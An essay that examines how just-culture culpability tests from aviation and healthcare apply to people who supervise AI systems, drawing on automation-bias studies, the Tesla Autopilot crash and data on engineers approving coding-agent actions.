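# Applying just culture culpability tests to humans who supervise AI systems

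## Just culture and the people who supervise AI systems

Just culture is an approach to accidents and near misses in which an organisation does not punish people for honest mistakes but still holds them accountable for reckless or malicious conduct. Airlines, air traffic services, hospitals and railways use it. After an incident, managers typically work through a culpability test, a fixed series of questions about what the person intended, knew and could have done. They use the answers to decide whether the person gets support, coaching or discipline.

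Those questions assume that the person was doing the work, such as the pilot who set the altitude or the nurse who drew up the drug. Many people now monitor, check, approve or override what an AI system does instead. "Supervisor" here means a person with that task, not a line manager. When the system fails, the supervisor is often the human closest to the failure. Can a test built for the pilot who set the wrong altitude also judge the person who did not stop a machine from setting it? If not, what would have to change?

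### The bargain behind just culture

The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its standard form. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) starts from the point that an organisation learns about its hazards from the people closest to them. Those people have good reasons to keep quiet, because a report is extra work, managers may ignore it, and it may get the reporter or a colleague into trouble. If managers punish every error, they will hear about fewer of them. In healthcare, fear of blame remains a barrier to open communication, according to *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*.

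Some judges have still taken a punitive approach. In *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), Lord Denning ruled that a single failure to meet the required standard can justify dismissal if the job demands enough skill and the possible consequences are grave enough. Reason replies that every pilot and control room operator will fall short of the standard sooner or later, so employers would have to dismiss them all.

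Reason equally opposes a blanket amnesty for unsafe acts. A small proportion of them are egregious (sabotage, substance abuse, reckless non-compliance), and forgiving these would lack credibility with the workforce and offend natural justice. Reason therefore defines a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which the organisation encourages people to provide safety information, and even rewards them for it, while everyone knows where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

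Protection for people who report their own violations has always come with conditions. Reason reproduces the terms on which the US aviation regulator waived penalties for pilots who reported themselves to NASA's confidential reporting scheme. The violation had to be inadvertent and could not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot had to have committed no violation in the previous five years and had to file the report within ten days.

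The European Union later wrote the idea into law in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety occurrences in civil aviation. The regulation defines just culture as one that does not punish front-line operators and others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The word "omissions" matters for supervisors because most of their errors are failures to act, such as not braking, not querying a decision or not vetoing it. The word "training" matters too because, as Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) point out in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer that never taught its staff how an AI assistant fails has weakened its own case against them.

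"Gross negligence" is the hard part of the definition. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, stress that it is a regulatory term and does not come from human factors, the research field that studies how people perform and err at work. The regulation's list of definitions omits it, and Article 16 comes closest to defining it. That article withdraws protection in cases of wilful misconduct, or where someone has shown a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure to take the care evidently required in the circumstances, resulting in foreseeable damage or a serious loss of safety. *Obvious*, *evidently* and *foreseeable* all depend on what the person could have seen coming, which is harder to settle when the failure was in a neural network whose workings nobody on shift could inspect. Even without AI, the term does not have one meaning across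 Europe. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a Lund University thesis, concluded that it is unrealistic to hope for a single European understanding of the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

The difference between ordinary negligence and recklessness also matters for supervision. In Reason's summary of the law, a reckless person deliberately takes an unjustifiable risk. A negligent person brings about a consequence that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, and a court need not consider the negligent person's state of mind. A supervisor whose attention drifted took no deliberate risk. If such a supervisor is legally liable at all, it will usually be for negligence, which depends on what a reasonable supervisor would have noticed.

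### Cause, culpability, liability and accountability

Arguments about blame after an AI failure often confuse four different things. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a case in which a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine for a patient, and the hospital blames the nurse, whose job is now to be the human in the loop, for not catching the error.

The nurse's approval, the chatbot's output and the decision to put the chatbot on the ward were all causes of the harm. Whether the nurse is *culpable*, meaning that they deserve blame, is a separate question. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, treats causing an outcome as generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. A culpability test helps decide whether a person who contributed to a harm also deserves blame for it.

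*Liability* concerns who must by law pay compensation, obey a court order or undergo punishment. It does not always go with causing a harm or being to blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* notes the exception of vicarious responsibility, where someone answers for a harm without having contributed to it. This exception is important here because it can require a hospital to pay for a nurse's mistake.

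*Accountability* here means the nurse's duty to explain what they saw on the screen, what they did, and why it made sense at the time. Researchers use the word inconsistently. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* reserves it for being open to moral sanction, which is close to what culpability means here. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on clinical AI, defines it as both justifying one's clinical actions and being held liable for their effects. Under a definition like that, a request for an explanation is partly an accusation, and staff can be expected to treat it as one.

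Under European aviation law, a person can owe a full account of an incident without deserving blame for it. Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers must report certain occurrences within 72 hours, and authorities and employers may not use the information to attribute blame or liability. According to the regulation's preamble, someone who intentionally withholds a required report can lose protection and face a penalty. The preamble also leaves third parties free to bring civil claims, so a person cleared by their employer may still be sued over the same incident.

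*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* distinguishes tasks from moral and legal duties, which explains why supervisors are so exposed to blame. People can hold all three through their roles, but AI systems can hold only tasks because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. When a car's software takes over the task of spotting obstacles, the duty to avoid hitting them stays with a person who has largely stopped doing the spotting. This leads to what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

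### Four kinds of supervisor

Supervising an AI system can mean very different work. Four common forms differ in what the person sees, decides and can stop.

| Supervisor | Sees | Decides | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | The road and the car's movements, but often not what the software has missed | Whether to take over | The car, if seconds remain |
| Clinician reading an AI finding | The finding and the patient's other information, rarely the reasoning behind the finding | Whether to act on it | A treatment, before it begins |
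| Air traffic controller given an AI suggestion | The traffic picture and the suggestion | Whether to turn it into an instruction | The suggestion, before it reaches a pilot |
| Engineer approving an AI agent's actions | A proposed command or edit, or a log of a run in progress | Whether to approve each step or let the agent run | The next action, though not always the effects of the last one |

Of the people who supervise AI systems, drivers have the least time to react. In May 2016, Joshua Brown was killed near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla Model S, driving on Autopilot, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, which described the software's failure and the driver's as the same. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the system was not designed to identify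 a truck crossing its path and could not have done so. Brown was the only safeguard against that hazard, and the Board also found that the car's design allowed drivers to disengage from driving for long periods.

A clinician usually has more time to think but less information. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, use a system for treating sepsis to argue that clinicians have less control over an AI tool's decisions, and less understanding of how it reaches them, than standard practices of assigning blame assume. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians may come to bear legal liability for errors they could do little about. Most of the wider literature has not adopted this view. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, thirteen papers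 held that the clinician remains responsible, while only two noted how far influence over the decision had spread to vendors, developers and workflow designers.

The controller's position is still partly hypothetical, since *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) forecast that AI assistants would reach cockpits and control centres over the coming decade. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023), Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law at Messina, uses two cases to show the difficulty. In one, the controller declines the AI's correct suggestion and an incident follows. In the other, the controller follows a wrong suggestion, which leads to an incident. An investigator who knows the outcome can fault the controller both times, for ignoring good advice or for trusting bad advice. Franchina asks whether the controller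 has any duty to follow the AI at all.

Many engineers already approve the actions of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, running commands and editing files. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and Anthropic's sample for October 2025 to April 2026 included about 235,000 people.

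By default, users must approve every action, according to the Anthropic study reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to Anthropic figures relayed by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interprets this as a deliberate move from checking each action to monitoring the run, not as a sign of recklessness. That is a plausible reading of the average, but it doesn't establish whether a particular engineer was still watching when an agent deleted the wrong files. The figures do show that engineers have an unusual degree of control over how they supervise agents, so an inquiry into a failed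 run may have to judge a settings change made weeks earlier as well as the moment of the failure.

### Proposals to bring just culture to AI

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made an early case for using just culture with AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, and applies them to AI. One lesson is that operator error is a product of the operator's work environment. Another is that blame is the enemy of safety, and Dobbe proposes just culture as the remedy.

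Dobbe takes this remedy from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. An organisation should design a process for dealing with adverse events that is separate from performance reviews, makes clear how judgments are reached and allows appeals. It should choose participants so that people who know the work have a say, and decide who makes that choice so that management does not simply impose the process.

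This advice is sensible, but it leaves open where the line between acceptable and culpable conduct falls. A company could follow it fully and still have no way to tell an engineer who skimmed one approval from an engineer who approved everything unread. In the chapter's conclusion, Dobbe also calls it naive to expect system safety methods to carry over to AI straightforwardly. The chapter's example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes shows a company making dangerous design choices in an industry famous for its safety culture.

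Other proposals concern institutions. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses an argument by Chatzipanagiotis that incident reporting under the EU's AI Act should follow aviation by separating reports from liability and having independent authorities investigate. Macrae, in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, also looks to air crash investigators for lessons in governing AI safety. Both proposals would change what happens to a report after it is filed, but neither provides a method for judging the supervisor.

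The two articles on AI in *HindSight 35* (2023), an issue of the safety magazine of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, deal more closely with the individual. Baumgartner and Malakis want to redefine just culture for AI, while Franchina would leave the principle as it is and count the AI as one more player, arguing that it would be unfair to load all responsibility onto humans and their duty of oversight. For legal liability, Franchina proposes a sliding scale that would keep the traditional tests of intent and causation where a human supervises the AI or the AI is transparent, and adapt them where the AI acts autonomously or opaquely. But a controller who supervises a neural network assistant is supervising an opaque system, so both parts of the rule apply.

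## How the culpability tests work

A manager judging a supervisor after an AI failure will probably start from a test that safety-critical industries already use. Reason published the best-known one, a decision tree, in 1997. Airlines adapted it, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England based its own guidance on Reason's work. The main alternative is a simpler model from David Marx, whose consultancy taught it to American hospitals.

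### Reason's decision tree

Reason designed the tree for accidents and for serious incidents in which people narrowly averted a bad outcome. An accident usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people, so the assessor applies the tree to each act separately.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend the actions? | Ask about the consequences | Go to substances |
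| Did they intend the consequences? | Sabotage, malevolent damage or suicide | Go to substances |
| Had they taken an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if they took it for a medical condition | Go to violations |
| Were they knowingly violating safe operating procedures? | Ask about the procedures | Go to the substitution test |
| Were the procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? | Possible reckless violation | System-induced violation |
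| Do they pass the substitution test? | Ask about their history | Ask about training |
| Were there deficiencies in training, selection or experience? | System-induced error | Possible negligent error |
| Do they have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless error, but corrective training or counselling indicated | Blameless error |

Reason starts with intention, following the criminal law principle that an act without a guilty mind is usually not a crime. If someone intended both the act and the harm, the case is probably criminal and beyond what an employer can handle alone. Someone who failed to do what they intended, for example by pressing the wrong button, has made a slip or lapse, which Reason regards as generally the least blameworthy kind of error. Someone who acted as intended but did not want the result has made a mistake or committed a violation.

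Reason illustrates the substance question with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard a clearance to 7,500 feet as 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to that altitude, which was about 300 feet lower than the airfield. The aircraft came out of the cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and only the captain's prompt action prevented a crash. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness and nausea. Reason considers this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

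The violation question works differently for slips and lapses than for deliberate violations. If the person made a slip or lapse, the assessor asks what they were doing at the time. Someone who was knowingly breaking a safety procedure is more culpable for the slip, because they should have realised that violations make errors more likely and more dangerous. If the person broke the procedure on purpose, their culpability depends largely on the procedure itself. Staff sometimes have to break a bad rule to get the job done, and Reason suggests letting a "jury" of the person's peers decide whether this was such a case.

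The substitution test comes from Neil Johnston. The assessor imagines replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the replacement would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, Johnston argues, blame only obscures faults in the system and falls on one of its victims. Reason adds a version in which colleagues must say whether they could be sure they would not have done the same or something similar.

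These wordings set different standards. Suppose one competent technician in ten would misread a certain gauge. A technician who misread it fails Johnston's version, because a replacement would probably have read it correctly. The same technician passes if the test asks whether a competent peer *could* have made the error, as Reason words it when explaining the tree. For errors that most people avoid most of the time, the choice between "would" and "could" may decide whether the person passes.

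A person who fails the substitution test can still escape blame. A technician who miswired a signal box helped cause the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A well-trained technician would not have worked that way, but this one was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate training or supervision. Reason classes the miswiring as a system-induced error. The assessor considers negligence only after ruling out deficiencies like these.

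The final question, about earlier unsafe acts, does not necessarily affect blame for the current act. Some people are more absent-minded than others, and Reason treats repeated slips as a reason for retraining or a change of job.

Reason draws the clearest line between substance abuse with and without mitigation. Sabotage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs are wholly unacceptable. The outcomes from mitigated substance abuse through to possible negligent error are a grey area that needs careful judgment, and the remaining outcomes are blameless unless something else aggravates them. Reason estimates, from experience, that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. System-induced violations fall in the grey area, which is awkward because Reason also holds that the problem in those cases lies more with the system than with the individual.

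Some versions of Reason's method put a foresight test before the substitution test. In Vietnam Airlines' *Just Culture decision tree for determining the culpability of unsafe acts*, the assessor asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to increase the chance of a safety-critical error. Examples include joking around on duty, working while fatigued after several shifts in a row, and using substandard or inappropriate equipment. A "yes" suggests culpability, but the assessor must still apply the substitution test because the person may have had reasonable cause.

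The wording requires that the person knew what they were doing and that an average operator could have seen the danger, but it does not make clear whether the person must have seen the danger too. An assessor who requires this will find far fewer people culpable than one who does not.

### Marx's categories and duties

Marx's guide for hospital executives, *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), began with four kinds of conduct. *Human error* means inadvertently causing, or nearly causing, a bad outcome by doing something other than what one should have done. *Negligence* means failing to recognise a risk that one should have recognised. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A *knowing violation* means deliberately breaking a rule, whether or not doing so creates much risk.

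These labels overlap, as Marx shows with three cases from blood transfusion services. In one, a technologist goes to fetch blood that a patient had stored for their own use. A colleague's question distracts the technologist, who returns with donor blood instead. A computer check catches the mistake, which Marx counts as both human error and negligence.

In another example, a patient complains about the bright lights, so a phlebotomist turns them off and labels the blood tubes at the nurses' station instead of at the bedside. The phlebotomist mistakenly puts the patient's label on someone else's tube, and the patient later has a moderately severe transfusion reaction. Marx finds error, negligence and a knowing violation, but not recklessness, because the phlebotomist did not perceive a significant risk in labelling the tubes away from the bedside.

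In the remaining case, a technologist who is on bad terms with the supervisor forges another colleague's initials to avoid asking for a required second check. The patient gets the right blood, and nobody is harmed. Marx still judges this conduct the most culpable of the three, because the technologist knew the risk of skipping the check and had no good reason to take it.

Marx argues against basing discipline on outcomes. Parkland Hospital in Dallas once gave nurses points for medication errors, and a nurse with more than 55 points could lose their job. An error that caused no harm added 5 points for its outcome, while a fatal one added 70. A conscientious nurse could therefore be dismissed for one fatal slip, while an intoxicated nurse whose error caused no harm could keep working.

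Marx argues that disciplining staff for every deliberate rule violation creates a different problem, because they will report that they followed the procedure and nobody will learn why people break it. One US airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and most of these violations had become normal practice without the workforce realising how much risk they added. Marx instead favours judging people by the risk they knowingly took.

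The later version of the model has three core behaviours. Shah, Portnoy and colleagues (2021), in *Just Culture for Medical Students*, teach the responses as consoling, coaching and punishing:

- **Human error** is an unintended slip, lapse or mistake. The manager consoles the person and redesigns the work.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a choice that raises risk where the person does not see the risk or wrongly thinks it justified. The manager coaches the person and removes whatever rewards the shortcut.
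- **Reckless conduct** is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager considers disciplinary action.

Knowing violations no longer have a category of their own. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* explains that the test for recklessness is whether the person consciously disregarded a risk, not a policy. An experienced pharmacist who rushes past drug interaction warnings knows the rule but may no longer see any danger in breaking it. ECRI adds that at-risk behaviour is often normal within a group and usually aims to help patients or colleagues, whereas reckless people know that others do not behave as they do and usually put themselves first.

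Group norms therefore affect the verdict. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx says that everyone would call it reckless for a physician not to scrub before an operation. Yet physicians on rounds probably clean their hands only about half the time they should, and nobody disciplines them because the culture accepts it. Marx concludes that a hospital that proclaims a practice reckless must also explain the risk to staff and then enforce the standard, or the practice will drift back into at-risk behaviour. Allowing for group norms is realistic about what employers can fairly punish, but it also makes a dangerous practice more forgivable as more people adopt it.

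*Just culture*, guidance from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, allows for discipline when someone continues at-risk behaviour despite both coaching and efforts to fix its causes. Once someone has had the danger explained to them, they can no longer easily claim that they did not see it.

Marx's later algorithm also separates three duties an employee can owe: to avoid causing unjustifiable risk or harm, to follow a procedure, and to produce an outcome. BETA Healthcare Group (2018) trains managers to apply the first, which is the broadest.

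The difference lies partly in who controls the work. A hospital that sets a procedure for labelling blood has designed the task, so an assessor must ask whether staff could follow it. When a hospital requires staff to arrive on time, it leaves the method to them and looks at the result, often with some tolerance for failure. *Developing Strong Action Plans to Improve Patient Safety* (Barr, Snyder and Brondum, 2023) includes a training example in which a hospital permits up to three late arrivals in a quarter before it starts counselling. One act can also breach more than one duty, as when the phlebotomist both broke a procedure and put a patient at risk.

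### The NHS test

The NHS in England has replaced its test twice. NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced the Incident Decision Tree, which the National Patient Safety Agency had based on Reason's work. NHS England published the current test, the *Being fair tool*, on 9 May 2025. The Social Partnership Forum, a body for NHS employers and unions, states that the tool replaces the just culture guide, although NHS England's page for the older guide does not mention this.

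Managers may use the new tool only if the concern relates to a patient safety incident and a review of the wider system has already begun. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must apply it together. Before starting, they consider three questions from Sidney Dekker: who is hurt, what they need, and who is responsible for meeting that need.

The substitution test comes first. If the review indicates that peers with comparable experience and qualifications would have acted the same way, the managers return to examining the system. If not, or if they are unsure, the managers check whether the person received the training their peers had, whether they themselves have considered the person's background, and whether supervision was in line with expected practice. If the answer to any of these is "no" or unknown, they talk to the person's supervisor or education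 lead and then return to the system review. After that, they continue with the tool only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

The foresight test comes next and differs from the airline version. The managers ask whether an agreed protocol or accepted practice covered the conduct, and whether that protocol or practice was workable and reflected what staff really do. If either answer is no, they return to the system review. Neither question is about what the individual knew or foresaw.

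The managers ask about deliberate harm only after that. Any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm may lead to a referral to a professional regulator or the police. If there are signs of substance use or ill health, the managers follow the organisation's health procedures. The last question is whether there were mitigating circumstances. If there were none, the possible responses are remediation, supervision, additional training or disciplinary action.

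In Reason's tree, the assessor asks about the person's intentions before comparing the person with anyone else. NHS England reverses the order, so managers must first consider whether the incident reveals anything unusual about the individual. This makes it harder for them to start by suspecting that person. It also gives great weight to the judgment of what peers would have done, and NHS England uses "would", which is stricter than "could".

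### How the categories compare with legal fault

Marx drew on the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The code has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The full version of Marx's later model, as Barr and colleagues teach it, has five behaviours: purpose, knowledge, reckless behaviour, at-risk behaviour and human error. In both schemes, a person acts with purpose if they consciously aim at harm, and with knowledge if they are practically certain that harm will follow.

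The definitions of recklessness differ more than their shared wording suggests. In the criminal law textbook that Reason quotes, whether a risk is justifiable depends on the social value of the activity and the probability of harm, and the risk-taker's opinion does not settle it. ECRI, by contrast, calls people reckless only if they understand that the risk is unjustified.

A nurse might skip an identity check, knowing that this could kill a patient but sincerely and wrongly believing that the delay would be worse. A court could find the nurse reckless, while a manager following ECRI would class the choice as at-risk behaviour and offer coaching. Managers should therefore not assume that someone they have coached is safe from prosecution.

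The schemes differ most in how they treat negligence. In *Negligence*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes three meanings of the word: creating an unjustifiable risk, failing to act as a reasonable person would, and being unaware of a risk one should have noticed. Lawyers often use the third meaning, culpable inadvertence, to separate negligence from recklessness, but Marx's later model has no category for such inadvertence.

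Reason describes someone who picks up a gun, believes it to be unloaded, points it at another person and pulls the trigger. This is negligence if any reasonable person would have realised that the gun might be loaded. In Marx's terms it is at-risk behaviour, because the person chose to act without recognising the risk. Marx gives the example of a physician who means to prescribe 10 mg of a drug but writes 100 mg. This is also negligence, because the physician should have noticed, but Marx's later model treats it as human error because the act was a slip. The law puts both people in the same category, while Marx's model prescribes coaching for the person with the gun and consolation for the physician.

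The omission reflects a dispute about punishing negligence. Marx's 2001 guide quotes the legal scholars Robinson and Grall, who argue that a negligent person is unaware of the harm they may cause and so is arguably neither blameworthy nor deterrable. The Model Penal Code's commentary, however, argues that the threat of punishment gives people an extra motive to take care before they act. Both points can be true, because a threat cannot stop a slip already under way but might persuade someone to double-check a dose or put their phone away before starting a shift.

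Marx thought that hearing about negligent errors would improve safety more than punishing them, though he acknowledged that most companies at the time allowed discipline for negligence. His view is a reason not to punish negligent people, but it does not show that they are free of fault. A manager who uses only the three later categories cannot record that someone was at fault for not noticing.

The other tests allow such a finding. Reason's tree calls it "possible negligent error". The *Being fair tool* has no name for it but can lead to the same result. For example, a properly trained and supervised nurse might, through inattention, depart from a workable protocol that their peers would have followed. If there is no sign of recklessness, ill health or mitigating circumstances, the nurse reaches the tool's final exit, where the options range from remediation to discipline. The same lapse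 could therefore lead to consolation in a hospital that uses Marx's model and a disciplinary hearing in an NHS hospital. This difference matters to supervisors of AI systems because inattention is one of the most common things their critics will accuse them of.

Negligence law uses the reasonable person to separate careful people from careless ones. The Nebraska Coalition for Patient Safety's *Just Culture* (2019), a set of training slides adapted from the curriculum of Marx's firm, instead uses the reasonable person to mark the boundary between at-risk and reckless behaviour, and equates this standard with the substitution test. But the slides define recklessness by what the individual consciously disregarded. A comparison with peers can provide evidence about that, since a risk that everyone else saw was probably visible to this person too, though it cannot prove that the person consciously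 disregarded the risk.

### The technician and the unapproved tool

An aircraft maintenance case in Cromie's *Just Culture’s shifting “line in the sand”*, a presentation from Trinity College Dublin, shows how much the result depends on the facts the assessor collects. George, a junior technician, used an unapproved tool. The tool damaged the part, which cost the company $200,000. The possible outcomes for George are no discipline, a verbal warning, a written warning, a final written warning or dismissal. The presentation also reports that staff at one company differed in how much discipline they started from, and it cites Dekker's objection to fixed lines between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

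On these facts, George falls in the grey area of Reason's tree. He meant to use the tool but did not mean to damage the part, and nothing suggests drink or drugs. If he knew the tool was unapproved, he knowingly violated a procedure, and since nothing suggests the procedure was unworkable, the result is a possible reckless violation. If he did not know, the assessor skips to the substitution test, which needs more facts than are given here.

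Marx's model gives no firm result yet. George chose to use the tool, so using it was not human error. Whether it was at-risk or reckless depends on whether he saw a serious risk to the part and went ahead anyway, and the bare facts don't show that either. Marx rejects inferring recklessness from the broken rule or the size of the bill.

Cromie then adds five circumstances. The correct tool is expensive, and the company kept only one in stock. Another unit was using it, and George would have had to wait an hour. He had often seen more senior colleagues use the unapproved tool. His manager's last words before leaving for a safety board meeting were "that task better be done when I get back". That morning George had received a letter from his doctor saying he needed further tests on a small lump on his head.

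In Reason's tree, only the answer to whether the procedure was workable changes. George still intended the act but not the damage, and he probably still knew he was breaking a rule. But the company had required a particular tool, bought too few of them, and then pressed for the work to be finished. This moves the outcome from a possible reckless violation to a system-induced one.

The senior colleagues' habits support this result. Reason indicates that something like the substitution test has a part in judging system-induced violations, and George's peers were already doing what he did. Cromie reproduces a version of the tree from the airline Qantas that has labels for both aspects of the case. A violation is *situational* if it is committed under pressure to get the job done, and *routine* if ignoring the procedure is common practice.

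A strict assessor could still reject the change of outcome, arguing that an hour's delay is an inconvenience and that a procedure remains workable if it only takes longer. The best answer is that the manager had told a junior employee the delay was unacceptable. Without that remark, the case for calling the violation system-induced would be much weaker.

In Marx's model, the answer changes for one question, whether George consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A junior who sees experienced people use a tool regularly has good reason to think it safe enough, and George was trying to finish the company's work, not to benefit himself. His conduct is therefore at-risk behaviour. The manager should coach him about the danger, buy another approved tool and talk to the senior staff, whose example George was following.

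George does worse on the foresight test. Inappropriate equipment is one of Vietnam Airlines' own examples, and a shortage of the right tool does not make the wrong one safer. He could argue that the average operator in this workshop evidently did not recognise the danger. If the assessor measures him against operators generally, he fails the foresight test on either set of facts, and the substitution test is what clears him.

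The doctor's letter makes George more sympathetic but has little effect on his category. Reason's tree includes a question about medical conditions only for people who have taken an unauthorised substance. ECRI lists anxiety and preoccupation among the factors that make human error more likely, so the letter would matter more if George had picked up the wrong tool by mistake. If the incident had happened in a hospital, the letter would fit more clearly into the *Being fair tool*, under health or mitigating circumstances.

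The assessor would learn most of these facts only by asking for them. Barr and colleagues teach investigators to find out what happened, what normally happens, what the procedure requires, why the event occurred and how the organisation was managing the risk. Asking what normally happens would reveal the senior colleagues' habit, and asking how the company managed the risk would reveal that it had only one tool in stock. An investigator who asked only what George did and what the procedure required would still consider his act a possible reckless violation.

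## Missed failures and the substitution test

George, the technician who used the unapproved tool, had a good defense under the substitution test because more senior colleagues did the same. A supervisor who misses an AI system's failure may have a similar defense, because people are bad at catching occasional errors in a system that usually works. How bad they are depends heavily on the task. In some jobs, most competent people would miss the failure. The supervisor then passes the test, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should be doing the job in that form.

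### Why supervisors miss failures

People who watch passively for rare events get worse at detecting them over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article on automated cars by researchers who study how people work with automation, traces knowledge of this effect to the 1950s. The article criticises "leftover allocation", in which designers automate every task they can and leave the rest to a person. In a partly automated car, this leaves the driver mostly watching. The driver has too little to do for long stretches, loses track of the situation, and then has far too much to do when the system fails.

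Supervisors may also miss a failure because failures are rare. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when fewer of the images contain one, and only about 0.4% of a North American screening population has the disease. Much the same seems to be true of machine failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Improving an AI system can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the failures that remain.

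Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can occur without long periods of monitoring, as when a doctor looks at one recommendation for thirty seconds. It leads to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where someone does the wrong thing because the system recommended it.

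Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also looked at automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it seems to be working. It appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. If they are right, telling staff to stay alert does little good. Reason's tree also becomes harder to apply, because it counts an error as possibly negligent if the person fails the substitution test and had adequate training, even though that training may not have helped against automation bias.

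### Clinicians who received wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
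|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A replacement from any of these groups would probably have made the same error, so a radiologist who made it passes even the strict version of the substitution test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, though rarer errors might be harder to catch.

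Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham used a commercial tool instead. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool's prompts. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers caught (their sensitivity) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. But on healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers did better with the tool than without it.

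Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers looked at the images almost as often with the tool as without it. On the cancers that the tool missed, they fixated 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they worked unaided. This drop seems too small to explain the missed cancers by itself. A manager who knew only that a radiologist had missed a visible tumour could therefore be wrong to call it carelessness.

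Training did not solve the problem in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% in the group that received unaltered advice. About 70% of the physicians in both groups used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

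These results are less favourable to a physician who follows a wrong recommendation. If the physicians with the flawed advice did as well as the others on the three clean cases, they were wrong on about 38% of the flawed ones. They still diagnosed most of the flawed cases correctly, so another physician in the same position would probably have avoided the error.

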